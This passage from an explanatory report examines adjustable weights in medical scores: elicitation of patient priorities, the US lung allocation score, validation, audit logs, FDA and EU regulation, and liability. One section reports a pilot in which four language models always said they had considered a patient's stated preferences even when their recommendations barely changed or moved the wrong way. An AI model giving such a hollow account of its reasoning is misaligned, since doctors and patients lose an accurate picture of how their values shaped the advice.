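The pathologists' ratings resemble those of the physicians who preferred sliders in the antidepressant study. Doctors, like online workers, seem to enjoy having control. It is less clear that doctors' adjustments would do the same harm, because participants in the maths task had only the facts the model had, while a doctor sometimes knows more.

Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study of companies that forecast demand for their products, in which experts' large changes to computer forecasts reduced errors but their small changes didn't help. Large changes may more often reflect real information, such as a planned sales promotion, while small ones may more often reflect a wish to tinker.

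If doctors behave in the same way, a tight limit on adjustments would allow the useless changes and block the valuable ones. With a limit of two percentage points, a doctor couldn't adjust the score enough to account for Jack's seizure last year. A medical tool could allow small adjustments freely and require doctors to name a fact that justifies a larger one. The experiments support the limit better than the exception, since none of them gave participants private information.

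Other differences could make doctors more or less willing to use an algorithm. Doctors are confident in their skills, and Sele and Chugunova suggest that experts rely less on recommendations than their participants did. Doctors may also worry about being blamed for ignoring a score, or for following it. The online workers chose a method once or twice in a single session for a small bonus, whereas doctors decide with every patient, often in a hurry.

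Unlike the forecasting tasks, outcome weights also have no right answers, so an experiment on them has to measure whether patients get treatments that suit their priorities and whether they do better on those treatments.

### A trial that could decide the matter

The PETRUSHKA trial couldn't isolate the effect of control. To do that, a trial needs to give every doctor the same model and vary only what they can change in it.

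A diagnostic score, such as one for blood clots in the lungs, would be a good subject. Treatment can hide the true risk of dying, as it did for pneumonia patients with asthma, but scans and three months of follow-up can usually show whether a clot was there. The researchers could randomise emergency departments, because doctors in the same department would talk about their tools, to one of three versions:

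1. a locked score
2. a score whose predicted risk doctors can adjust by up to five percentage points
3. a score whose weights doctors can adjust, with the same five-point limit on how far the risk can move

The equal limits would correct the main weakness of the share-price experiment, in which one kind of control was much stronger than the other. Doctors in all three groups could still overrule the recommendation if they recorded a reason.

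Doctors would have to be free to ignore the tool, or the trial couldn't measure whether control over the weights encourages them to use it. The software would save the locked prediction for every eligible patient, including those whose doctor never opened the tool. Researchers could then count how many of the score's errors doctors corrected and how many of its correct recommendations they wrongly changed. They would compare all eligible patients in each group, because a tool that improves decisions only for the few doctors who use it may do little for the department. The trial should last at least several months so that the novelty of the sliders can wear off.

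Outcome weights need a separate trial, in which some patients and doctors set the weights together and others use fixed ones. Patients would record what matters most to them before seeing any ranking. Researchers would later check whether the treatment matched those priorities, and compare remission, side effects and how many patients stopped the drug. If adjustable weights reduced the share who stopped within eight weeks from 17%, the rate with PETRUSHKA, to 14%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomising clinics instead of individual patients would raise that number.

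## Whose priorities should the weights express?

Jack, his doctor, the company that built the software and the health service that pays for his drugs might each set the weight-gain slider differently. More data wouldn't settle such a disagreement, so somebody has to decide whose priority counts.

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy who is rather short but has no clear hormone deficiency. Two years of daily growth-hormone injections might make him slightly taller or do nothing, and in rare cases could harm him. The boy and his doctor may disagree about whether two extra centimetres justify the treatment, and the insurer and the drug company have money at stake. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4, a large language model, to assess the case in the role of the doctor, the insurer and the parents, and its assessment changed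 with the role.

### Values inside the ranking, or after it

Much of the debate among ethicists started with Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* notes that it ranked them by how much they lengthened life, not by the quality of that life. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall objected that patients could express their values only by reacting to a finished list. A woman who would accept a shorter life to avoid months of vomiting finds the treatment she wants near the bottom and has to argue for it. McDougall called for "value-flexible" systems, in which each patient's own values drive the ranking.

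The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disagreed in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, which separates advice from decisions. On this view, Watson supplies evidence, the doctor and patient decide, and only the decision has to involve the patient. Di Nucci also thinks machine learning is well suited to personalising care, but worries that adding the patient's point of view to the calculation might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that these systems bring both risks and opportunities for shared decisions.

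Di Nucci's distinction works well for predictions. Jack's dislike of gaining weight shouldn't change his predicted chance of remission on bupropion. The distinction works less well for rankings, because nobody can rank treatments with mixed benefits and harms without weighting the outcomes. Even ranking purely by survival expresses a priority, since it gives every other outcome a weight of zero. *Owning Decisions* similarly argues that an AI can get all the facts right and still evaluate them differently from its user. The worry about opacity is reasonable if the software blends everything into one number, but it mostly disappears if the screen shows the predictions and the weights separately.

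Even a system whose goal matches the patient's can give unsuitable advice. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes Alice, who would put up with severe discomfort to live longer, but only because she hopes to see her granddaughter born. Suppose the birth is seven months away. One treatment gives every patient six months, and another gives half of them two months and the other half nine. The first has the higher average survival, 6 months against 5.5, but only the second gives Alice any chance of meeting her granddaughter. No weight on average survival can express what she wants. The tool would have to predict her chance of being alive in seven months instead.

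Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a way to test the dispute. Researchers who study decision aids for patients already measure value-congruence, which is how well the chosen treatment matches what the patient says matters. A hospital could compare value-congruence between patients who see a fixed ranking and those who set the weights themselves. If it were equal in both groups, Di Nucci's view that patients can bring in their values afterwards would look much stronger.

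### Thresholds that patients never see

A tool that only tells a doctor whether to recall a patient for more tests also has a priority built in, because its developers chose the decision threshold. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a commentary in *Nature Medicine* by the ethicist Kathleen Creel and colleagues, who object to this practice. Some patients fear a missed cancer above all, while others badly want to avoid an unnecessary procedure. Creel and colleagues want the software either to show the probability, so that doctor and patient can apply their own threshold, or to tailor its recommendation to the patient, with a clinician involved in both cases.

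One proposal is to give patients a short questionnaire before the scan. A patient might say, for example, whether she would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour than risk missing a cancerous one.

Such an answer is hard to turn into a number. Stanford HAI suggests that a patient who is averse to treatment might have a threshold of 90% or higher. By the odds rule for thresholds, a 90% threshold would make one unnecessary follow-up as bad as nine missed cancers. Very few people who dislike hospitals mean anything so extreme. A questionnaire should therefore show patients the trade-off their answers imply and let them correct it.

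Some patients will have no opinion, or won't want to give one, so the tool still needs a default. If most people keep the default, whoever picks it will set the threshold for most patients.

### When everyone should have the same weights

One argument for fixed weights is that patients with the same illness and the same wishes should get the same advice. Clinicians suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for the ovarian tumour model, so if each set their own, a woman's operation could depend on who was on duty. This is a good argument against using the doctor's priorities but a weaker one against using the patient's, because it is not unjust for two women to get different advice when they want different things.

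Adjustable weights might also favour confident, well-informed patients, who find it easier to say what they want. A hospital could reduce this advantage by having staff help every patient set the weights, though that takes time.

The case for fixed weights is much stronger when one patient's choice affects others. If a clinic can do 50 biopsies a week, a man who insists on a 2% threshold may delay the biopsy of someone with a 20% risk. Jack's choice of antidepressant, by contrast, doesn't affect other patients as long as the drugs cost about the same. It makes sense for patients to set the weights when they bear most of the consequences, and for a public body to set them when patients compete for limited care.

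Such a body may have to choose predictive weights too. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine in the blood, and the estimate helps determine who can join the transplant waiting list. Yu and colleagues explain that, until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to make the estimate more accurate, but critics said it could delay Black patients' transplants. A national task force recommended an equation refitted without race, to balance accuracy with fairness. An individual doctor couldn't sensibly make that choice one patient at a time, because it changes who joins the waiting list and when.

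### Labels for the values in a system

Buyers and patients can object to a system's priorities only if they know them. The Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare (RAISE) Symposium has proposed "Values In the Model" labels, which would work like nutrition labels. The labels would distinguish priorities about money and resources from priorities about the individual patient, such as how much risk to accept.

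In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) ran a pilot to see what a label might contain. Four language models each received two cases, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Each case had one version in which the patient expressed no preferences and 12 in which the patient made a statement, for instance that quality of life mattered more than its length. The models recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

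| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a stated preference | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 62.5% |

All four models acknowledged the patient's wishes every time, even when their recommendations barely changed or changed in the wrong direction. So a doctor who reads that the AI has "considered" a patient's values learns very little about how those values affected the recommendation.

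It is less clear how much the recommendations should have changed. A patient with chest discomfort may need certain tests whatever she prefers. The models also rated themselves, and no clinician checked those ratings. Because the pilot had only two cases, it is more useful for designing a label than for choosing a model. GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4 for the heart case and 3 for the cancer case, so a label would need separate figures for different branches of medicine. Developers also replace their models every few months, and each new version would need to be tested.

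Basu also used the heart case to test six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive to the patient's preferences. When the model had to score every treatment option in a table, its changes went in the expected direction for five of eight preferences instead of four. When it had to list the patient's values first, its average response to the preferences shrank slightly. None of the differences was statistically significant. Sliders have a clear advantage, since moving one changes a drug's score by an amount anyone can calculate.

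### Turning priorities into numbers

All these proposals assume that people can say how much each outcome matters to them. The simplest method is direct rating, where people give each outcome a mark or move a slider. But people often find everything important. If Emma gives four outcomes 9, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10, their weights are 28%, 25%, 25% and 22%, which are nearly equal.

Pairwise comparison forces her to choose between outcomes. In the best-known version, the analytic hierarchy process, she compares two outcomes at a time and rates how many times more important one is than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose she rates remission 2 against sexual dysfunction and 8 against weight gain, and sexual dysfunction 2 against weight gain. The software fills in the reverse comparisons as fractions. Each outcome then has three numbers, including a 1 for the comparison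 with itself. The software can multiply them, take the cube root and scale the results to add up to 100%.

| | Remission | Sexual dysfunction | Weight gain | Cube root of the product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2.52 | 64% |
| Sexual dysfunction | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Weight gain | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.40 | 10% |

Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If remission matters twice as much as sexual dysfunction, and sexual dysfunction twice as much as weight gain, remission should matter four times as much as weight gain, not eight. The method produces a compromise ratio of about 6.4. The software can also flag the mismatch and prompt her to reconsider, which direct rating can't do. However, the questionnaire is longer, since n outcomes need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 15 for six outcomes.

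Neither method shows Emma how much the five drugs differ on each outcome, but swing weighting includes these differences in the question. Emma imagines a drug that is as bad as the worst of the five on every outcome, then picks the outcome she would most like to improve to the level of the best. That improvement, called a swing, gets 100 points, and she rates the other swings against it.

| Swing from worst to best | Emma's points | Weight |
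|---|---|---|
| Risk of weight gain, 50% to 1.2% | 100 | 40% |
| Risk of sexual dysfunction, 25% to 3% | 60 | 24% |
| Chance of remission, 39% to 46% | 50 | 20% |
| Risk of fatigue, 35% to 3% | 40 | 16% |

Emma still cares about recovery, but remission now has only 20% of the weight because the drugs differ little in how likely they are to bring it about. With these weights and rescaled scores, venlafaxine comes first with 80 points and bupropion second with 78. When her doctor simply gave remission 60% of the weight, rescaling put sertraline first, although it has the highest risk of sexual dysfunction. Swing weighting is the safest of the three methods for a tool that rescales its outcomes, but Emma would have to repeat it if her doctor removed mirtazapine and the ranges shrank.

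Health economists also measure how much patients would sacrifice for better health. In a standard gamble, a patient chooses between living with an illness for certain and a treatment that either cures her or kills her. If she finds the two options equally good when the chance of a cure is 95%, life with the illness has a value of 0.95, on a scale where death is 0 and good health is 1. In a time trade-off, she says how much of her life she would give up to be healthy. Giving up one year in ten implies a value of 0.9. The same person can give both answers, because her choice in the gamble also reflects her fear of immediate death.

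Yu and colleagues warn that such answers depend on how researchers present the question. They cite a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, in which fewer people, even among doctors, chose surgery for lung cancer when the description gave the chance of dying instead of the chance of surviving. A tool can show both, but it will still influence people to some extent. The list of outcomes also has an influence. For the Australian men, a longer list of criteria changed the advice about prostate testing.

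### What doctors say and what they do

Researchers can infer a doctor's weights from decisions instead of asking for them. They fit a formula to the doctor's decisions about many patients, as Goldberg did with judgements of psychosis. If a history of diabetes raises the doctor's willingness to prescribe by 20 points and a family history of heart disease raises it by 4, the diabetes history has five times the weight, even if the doctor calls the two equally important.

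Stated and inferred weights often differ. In a 1971 review, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people tend to overstate the influence of minor facts and understate how heavily they rely on a few major ones. In 1995, Jonathan Evans and colleagues compared the two kinds of weight among general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs, and found a broadly similar pattern. The doctors believed they took more facts into account than their decisions reflected.

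A tool shouldn't necessarily use the inferred weights, because they include habits the doctor might be ashamed of, such as taking less trouble over patients who smoke. The stated weights may be closer to what the doctor would endorse on reflection, but nobody has tested them on a patient. A designer could show doctors both sets and ask them to explain the largest differences.

### Dividing up donor lungs

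The United States has tried most of these methods on a life-or-death decision, which patient gets a donor lung. Several hundred patients may be eligible for each lung. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules, used to sort them mainly by distance. Everyone within 250 nautical miles of the donor came before everyone further away, however ill they were.

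In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) inferred the weights implicit in the lung allocation rules. They fitted a points formula to 6,466 rankings of candidates for adult donors' lungs from 2018, and its rankings correlated at more than 0.9 with the real ones. In one example, one patient is 200 miles away with a medical priority of 50 out of 100, and another is 251 miles away with a priority of 90. Under the rules, the first patient was offered the lung because a sharp distance boundary separated the two. The formula has no such boundary and gives the first patient 1.6 points and the second 2.9, so it would reverse the order even though it was fitted to the old rankings.

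In the summer of 2020 the OPTN also asked people for their priorities by having them compare six attributes in pairs. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that 196 people took part, 44% of them transplant hospital staff and 31% patients, and that they spent eight minutes on average. The table compares their answers, counting each of six groups equally, with the old rules and the weights the OPTN later adopted.

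| Attribute | Implied by the old rules | Survey | Policy from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Age | 4% | 22% | 20% |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| Having donated an organ while alive | – | 11% | 5% |
| Distance and ease of placement | 81% | 10% | 10% |

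Distance gets as much as 81% of the weight because the calculation compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. If the furthest patient is 1,000 miles away, the same formula gives distance about 48% of the weight, and at 250 miles about 19%. Whether a weight comes from a survey or from real decisions, it is hard to interpret without knowing the range it covers.

The survey was a consultation rather than an opinion poll, and many of the patients who took part lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to (OPTN 2020, minutes of the lung committee's 15 October meeting). The groups also disagreed about how to divide 100% between urgency and survival after a transplant. The general public gave urgency 36%, transplant hospital staff gave it 56%, and the committee's own members gave it about 75%.

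Part of that gap came from the question's wording. The question was about surviving one year after a transplant, which nearly all recipients do, but many respondents wrote about living much longer. Committee members said they too would have answered differently if asked about long-term survival.

Six days later the committee looked at exchange rates that staff had calculated from the answers. An exchange rate is how much of one attribute has the same effect on the score as a given amount of another. The OPTN minutes (2020) give these rates for distance.

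| Change in a patient's prospects | Old rules | Committee's answers | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day less of expected survival without a transplant | 1.2 miles | 47 miles | 27.2 miles |
| One day more of expected survival after a transplant | 0.6 miles | 16.9 miles | 29.5 miles |

One member found the distances unsettling and said the answers would have been different if the original questions had included numbers. Swing weighting tries to fix this weakness of pairwise comparison. Another member reported that some patients had found the exercise stressful and felt as if they were "playing God". Staff had considered asking people to choose between detailed scenarios instead, but thought this worked less well with patients.

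The OPTN also built an interactive sensitivity tool that anyone could use online. Users could change the weights and see how patients moved in sample rankings, or compare two patients directly. The committee's members could enter their own survey answers and see who would have received the lung. Because the tool changed only sample rankings, people could experiment with the weights without affecting real patients or favouring one they knew.

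The survey was only one input to the final weights. The OPTN also had to follow federal rules, which require it to consider urgency, good use of organs, access and efficiency, and it ran simulations. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), a briefing to the OPTN's board, summarises these simulations.

| Simulated policy | Deaths on the waiting list | Recipients who died within two years | Median distance in nautical miles |
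|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| Efficiency 10%, urgency and later survival equal | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
| Efficiency 15%, urgency and later survival equal | 269 | 23.6% | 283 |
| Efficiency 20%, urgency and later survival equal | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |
| Efficiency 10%, urgency counted double | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |

The committee chose equal weights, the second row. Counting urgency double would have meant 29 fewer deaths on the waiting list in the simulation, but about 3 more deaths within two years for every 1,000 recipients. Equal weights were closer to the survey's answers. The committee had also by then extended the measure of later survival to five years, a change the two-year figures don't reflect. Someone who cares most about the patients closest to death could still reasonably prefer the last row.

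Other details reflect bargaining as much as principle. In an informal poll, 10 of 15 committee members wanted to drop the priority for people who had once donated an organ, since a kidney donor who later needs a lung doesn't need it because of the donation. The priority stayed in the score with a weight of 5%. The committee had consulted the committees for other organs about keeping the rule consistent across organs.

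Each patient's score is a weighted sum of ratings on several attributes. Urgency has a weight of 25%, so a patient with an urgency rating of 75.608 out of 100 gets 18.902 points for it. The rating scales also express priorities. The committee made the urgency scale steeper for patients with little time left, because one day is a quarter of the remaining time for someone with four days and a hundredth for someone with a hundred. It counted every day of survival after a transplant equally. If the score treats a patient unfairly, doctors can ask a review board for an exception on anything other than placement efficiency.

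### The lung score in use

The new score, which took effect in March 2023, ended the old rules' preference for identical blood types. People with blood group O can receive lungs only from group O donors, but those lungs can also go to people with other blood groups. Neeraj Sinha, who works for an organisation in the network, describes the result in a public comment on *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, a page from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the OPTN. Transplants for group O patients fell more than the simulations had predicted, and a correction in September 2023 increased them. The committee had meant to help patients who are hard to match, and its error was mainly in predicting how many points that would take.

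The early results are good overall. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) finds more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss of short-term survival. Access seems to have improved for women and short patients, but group O patients and those whose immune systems would reject most donors' lungs remain at a disadvantage. The new weights may not explain all of the improvement, because the supply of donor lungs and preservation technology were changing at the same time.

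In October 2025, HRSA's preliminary analyses linked the new score to a rise in allocation out of sequence, in which a lung goes to someone other than the next patient on the list. Even carefully chosen weights have no effect on lungs that bypass the ranking. On 20 November the OPTN's board used its emergency powers to raise placement efficiency from 10% to 15% of the score and cut the other weights in proportion. Urgency and later survival each fell from 25% to 23.6%.

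The change is larger than it sounds because every other attribute lost weight when efficiency gained it, so efficiency's value relative to any other attribute rose by 59%. Suppose a very sick patient is rated 60 for urgency and 30 for efficiency, and a patient nearer the donor is rated 40 and 70. Under the old weights, the sicker patient scores 5 points more on urgency and 4 fewer on efficiency, and ranks first. Under the new weights, with the same rating scales, the sicker patient scores 4.7 points more on urgency and 6 fewer on efficiency, and ranks second. The board also replaced the two efficiency scales with a single one based on distance, so real cases will differ somewhat.

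Patients and transplant doctors criticised the decision in comments to HRSA in May 2026. Several said that the lung committee had unanimously opposed it and that the board had not consulted the public first. The directors of a lung transplant programme in Florida feared that older patients with scarred lungs would receive fewer offers. One anonymous doctor wrote that allocation out of sequence was already declining under public scrutiny, and that the OPTN should have enforced its existing rules. Sinha proposed taking the five points only from the priority for children, who would still outrank nearly all adults.

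In the 2021 simulations, which give a rough estimate, raising the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% shortened the median distance by 70 nautical miles and added 9 deaths on the waiting list, although that version took all five percentage points from urgency and later survival. Shorter journeys also have value. One committee member, whose hospital had lost a transplant team in a plane crash, said that having to fly for an organ affected the hospital's decisions. People can therefore disagree about whether efficiency should get 15%.

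But the board raised the weight mainly to make hospitals follow the list, and data can show whether that works. HRSA expects the change to improve compliance but not to end the problem. Simply comparing the months before and after won't be enough, because closer scrutiny could also have reduced the number of lungs that bypass the list. The new weights were already in force while comments came in and the formal policy process continued.

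## How can an adjustable score be tested and regulated?

When the OPTN changed the weights in the lung score, every patient on the waiting list got the same new formula, and researchers could compare it with the old one. A score with sliders can have a different formula for each patient, which makes it hard to validate. A validation study compares a score's predictions with what happened to a new group of patients, and it normally tests only one set of weights. If doctors can set each of six weights to any of five positions, the tool contains 5⁶, or 15,625, different scores, and a good result for the standard one doesn't show that the others are safe.

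### Testing the corners of the range

Developers can make an adjustable score easier to test and regulate by limiting how far each weight can move. Suppose a logistic model has an intercept of −3 and weights of 0.8 and 0.6 for two findings, and doctors can raise or lower each weight by up to 50%. The table shows the predicted risk for a patient with both findings under the four combinations of minimum and maximum weights.

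| Weight of first finding | Weight of second finding | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (standard) | 0.6 (standard) | 16.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 9.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 15.4% |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 18.2% |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 28.9% |

This patient's risk stays between 9.1% and 28.9% under every permitted setting, because the risk rises steadily with each weight. Developers who think that range is too wide can tighten the limits on the weights or cap the change in the risk.

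The average logistic loss, which RiskSLIM minimises and which penalises confident mistakes, is also highest at a corner. This is because a logistic model's loss, along a straight line between two settings, never rises above the higher of its values at the two ends. If the loss is acceptable at every corner, it is acceptable everywhere in the range, at least for the patients in the test. The AUROC can be lower between corners than at any of them, so developers should also test the settings that doctors choose most often in a pilot. Six adjustable weights give 64 corners to test, but 20 give more than a million, which is a good reason to let doctors adjust only a few.

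Tests on old records can't show whether doctors adjust the weights for the right patients. That takes data from real use.

An adjustable score is much simpler to test if developers lock the predictive weights and let doctors change only the outcome weights. One validation study of the predictions then covers every slider position. Developers would still have to test whether doctors understand what a position means.

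Either kind of tool should show the standard result beside the adjusted one. This lets a doctor who changes predictive weights see which percentage comes from the validated score. The standard ranking in a tool with outcome weights doesn't have the same authority, because it only reflects someone else's priorities. A label such as "ranking with default priorities" would make this clear.

### A log entry and the question it answers

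Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, advise developers to check calibration, uncertainty and robustness before a medical AI system reaches clinical evaluation. They also advise designing the system to record its inputs, its predictions and the patients' true outcomes for later review. An adjustable score should also record its weights and the reason for any change to them.

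Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain and a leg in plaster. The department uses a score to estimate the risk of blood clots in the lungs. It scans patients straight away if their risk is above 15% and gives the others a blood test first. The log might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | 2.3 |
| Change | Weight of immobility raised from 0.8 to 1.1 |
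| Standard risk | 12.0% (blood test first) |
| Adjusted risk | 15.5% (scan) |
| Doctor's reason | Five weeks in plaster; the form counts this the same as three days in bed |
| Action | Scan |
| Outcome after three months | Clot found |

The clot doesn't prove the doctor right, since the standard score also predicts clots in 12 of every 100 such patients. But if many doctors give the same reason, an auditor can check whether patients with plaster casts have more clots than the standard score predicts. For 150 such entries, the standard score would predict 18 clots and the adjusted score about 23. If there were 30, the doctors would have found a fault in the score, and its designers should add plaster casts to the model for everyone. If there were 17, the adjustments would mainly have led to unnecessary scans.

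The auditor also needs data on patients in casts whose doctors did not change the weight. Without that comparison, a high number of clots could mean either that casts are dangerous or that doctors adjusted the score only for patients who already looked ill. Smaller faults take far more data to find. If the true rate were 15.5%, the audit would need about 720 entries to have an 80% chance of showing that 12% was too low. Few departments would collect that many, so hospitals would have to pool their logs.

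Treatment can make this comparison misleading, as it did in the pneumonia records. Suppose doctors rightly raise the predicted risk of death from 10% to 20% for 100 patients, then halve that risk with more aggressive treatment, and 10 die. The doctors would seem to have exaggerated, because the death rate matches the standard score's 10% exactly. Auditing predictions of a diagnosis, such as a blood clot, avoids this problem.

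Auditors can also use the logs to compare groups of patients. Among patients with a standard risk of 12%, doctors might raise the risk for 30 of every 100 men but only 15 of every 100 women. That difference alone doesn't prove bias, since the men may have had more facts that the score missed. The auditor should compare how often clots occurred in the men and women whose risk the doctors left unchanged. If 16% of those women had clots and 12% of those men did, doctors were probably overlooking reasons to raise the women's risk.

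An auditor can check the outcome weights by comparing the final slider positions with the priorities that patients stated beforehand, since clot rates can't show whether a weight was right. The auditor can also check whether the match is worse for some groups, such as patients who needed an interpreter.

### The American rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software only if it counts as a device. A 2016 law excludes decision-support software that meets four conditions, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document:

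1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information such as diagnoses and single test results.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

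A tool with adjustable outcome weights can meet the third condition fairly easily, because the FDA accepts a prioritised list of treatments as a recommendation. A score that produces a single risk meets it less easily, but the agency says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include software that estimates the risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant, but not software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours.

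The agency also considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because the doctor has no time to review the basis for its recommendation. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical. Developers of an emergency score for blood clots would therefore struggle to predict how the agency would treat it.

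For less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, the data they used, and any missing patient information. Sliders help by showing the doctor why one drug ranks above another, but they don't show where the predictions came from. Innolitics' transcript of the guidance, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), includes an example close to the antidepressant prototype, in which software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. The FDA would regulate this software as a device for three reasons that adding sliders wouldn't change: the doctor can't read the full studies, can't see which ones best match the patient, and isn't shown other considerations such as the drugs' warnings.

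The same condition is harder to meet when doctors can adjust predictive weights, because a doctor who changes one can no longer rely on validation results for the standard score. The guidance doesn't mention adjustable weights, so it's unclear whether developers must supply results for the whole range of weights a doctor can choose, though doing so would be safer.

Whether software counts as a device also depends on who receives its advice. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is a device under the FDA's interpretation. The Annalisa prostate tool, which Australian men used themselves, would therefore count as one in the United States, while a version for doctors might not.

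A device manufacturer usually needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid repeated applications with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current version, from August 2025, keeps these three parts. The 2024 version recommends a limited number of specific, testable changes, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for any that software will make automatically.

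The policy covers changes a manufacturer plans to make to its product, and the 2024 text doesn't address whether a doctor who moves a slider is changing the device or just using it. If the FDA authorised the device with that slider and range, moving it looks like ordinary use, like adjusting the volume on a hearing aid. Widening the range later, or using the logs to re-estimate the standard weights, would change the product and could go into a plan.

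*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the IMDRF, an international group of regulators, is also non-binding but comes closer to the case of a clinician adjusting a score at the bedside. It allows for changes that differ between hospitals or individual patients, and for changes that need a clinician's or patient's input. But the manufacturer must set acceptance criteria in advance and have a way to stop any change that fails them. A doctor can't run a validation study during a consultation, so a manufacturer that used such a plan for a slider would have to test the permitted range beforehand.

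### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk AI systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. Under EU law, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs one. A simple weighted sum may fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A score of this kind can still be a medical device.

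Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Whoever oversees a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the result. Sliders may help a doctor interpret a ranking, but they don't replace the power to reject it. Emma's doctor must be able to choose a drug that no slider position would put first. Article 14 doesn't mention user-set weights or require the standard result to stay on the screen. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. A log without the weights would be of little use for investigating an adjusted score. The Act doesn't expressly require the doctor's reason for changing them.

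These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment published in July postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. For a separate list of high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, the date is 2 December 2027. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets the European Commission limit particular duties where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the requirements for medical scores could change again before 2028.

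EU medical device law already applies to software changes. A manufacturer must tell its outside assessor about substantial changes, and for the highest-risk devices it needs approval for any change that could affect safety or performance. Anyone else who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's legal duties.

The law doesn't specifically address weight controls. A clinician who moves a slider within a range that the manufacturer has documented and the assessor has reviewed is probably just using the device. A hospital that redrew one of the model's curves in a program such as GAM Changer and put the edited model into service would probably be modifying the device. The hospital would then need evidence that the new version was safe, even if its doctors were right about the curve.

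### Who is liable when an adjusted score contributes to harm?

Suppose the standard weights give a woman with chest pain an estimated 17% risk of a clot, which would send her straight for a scan. Her doctor thinks anxiety explains her fast pulse and reduces the weight on pulse, which lowers the estimate to 14%. She has a blood test instead, which misses the clot, and she dies at home.

On one view, the doctor is responsible. Doctors have always had to justify their judgements, and this one could see the standard result and chose to change it. Courts usually ask whether a doctor acted with reasonable care, so she would have to show that a careful colleague might have made the same change. The manufacturer could also argue that it had warned doctors about the risks of adjusting the score, a common defence in American cases about drugs and devices.

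The opposing view is that the manufacturer built the slider and knew doctors would use it, so the fault lay in the product if it offered a setting the manufacturer had never tested or one that could hide a dangerous risk. New EU product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, support part of this argument. Under these rules, a manufacturer whose defective product causes harm is no less liable to the injured person because someone else's mistake contributed. The patient's family would still have to establish that the product was defective.

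The hospital might share the blame if it didn't train its doctors or if it ignored logs showing that doctors often lowered this weight for patients who turned out to have clots.

A sensible division of liability would hold the manufacturer responsible for whether the permitted range of weights is generally safe, and the doctor for whether a change suited the patient. This would give manufacturers a reason to test the most extreme combinations of weights and doctors a reason to record why they changed one. It is only a proposal, and courts will decide each case under their own national or state law.

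The log would be important evidence for both sides. If the standard risk had been 14.5% instead of 17%, the woman would have had the blood test first anyway, and the doctor's change would have made no difference to her care. Doctors may worry that every entry could be used against them and leave the weights alone even when they have relevant information that the score leaves out. But without a log, a doctor with a good reason would have to prove it from memory, perhaps years later.

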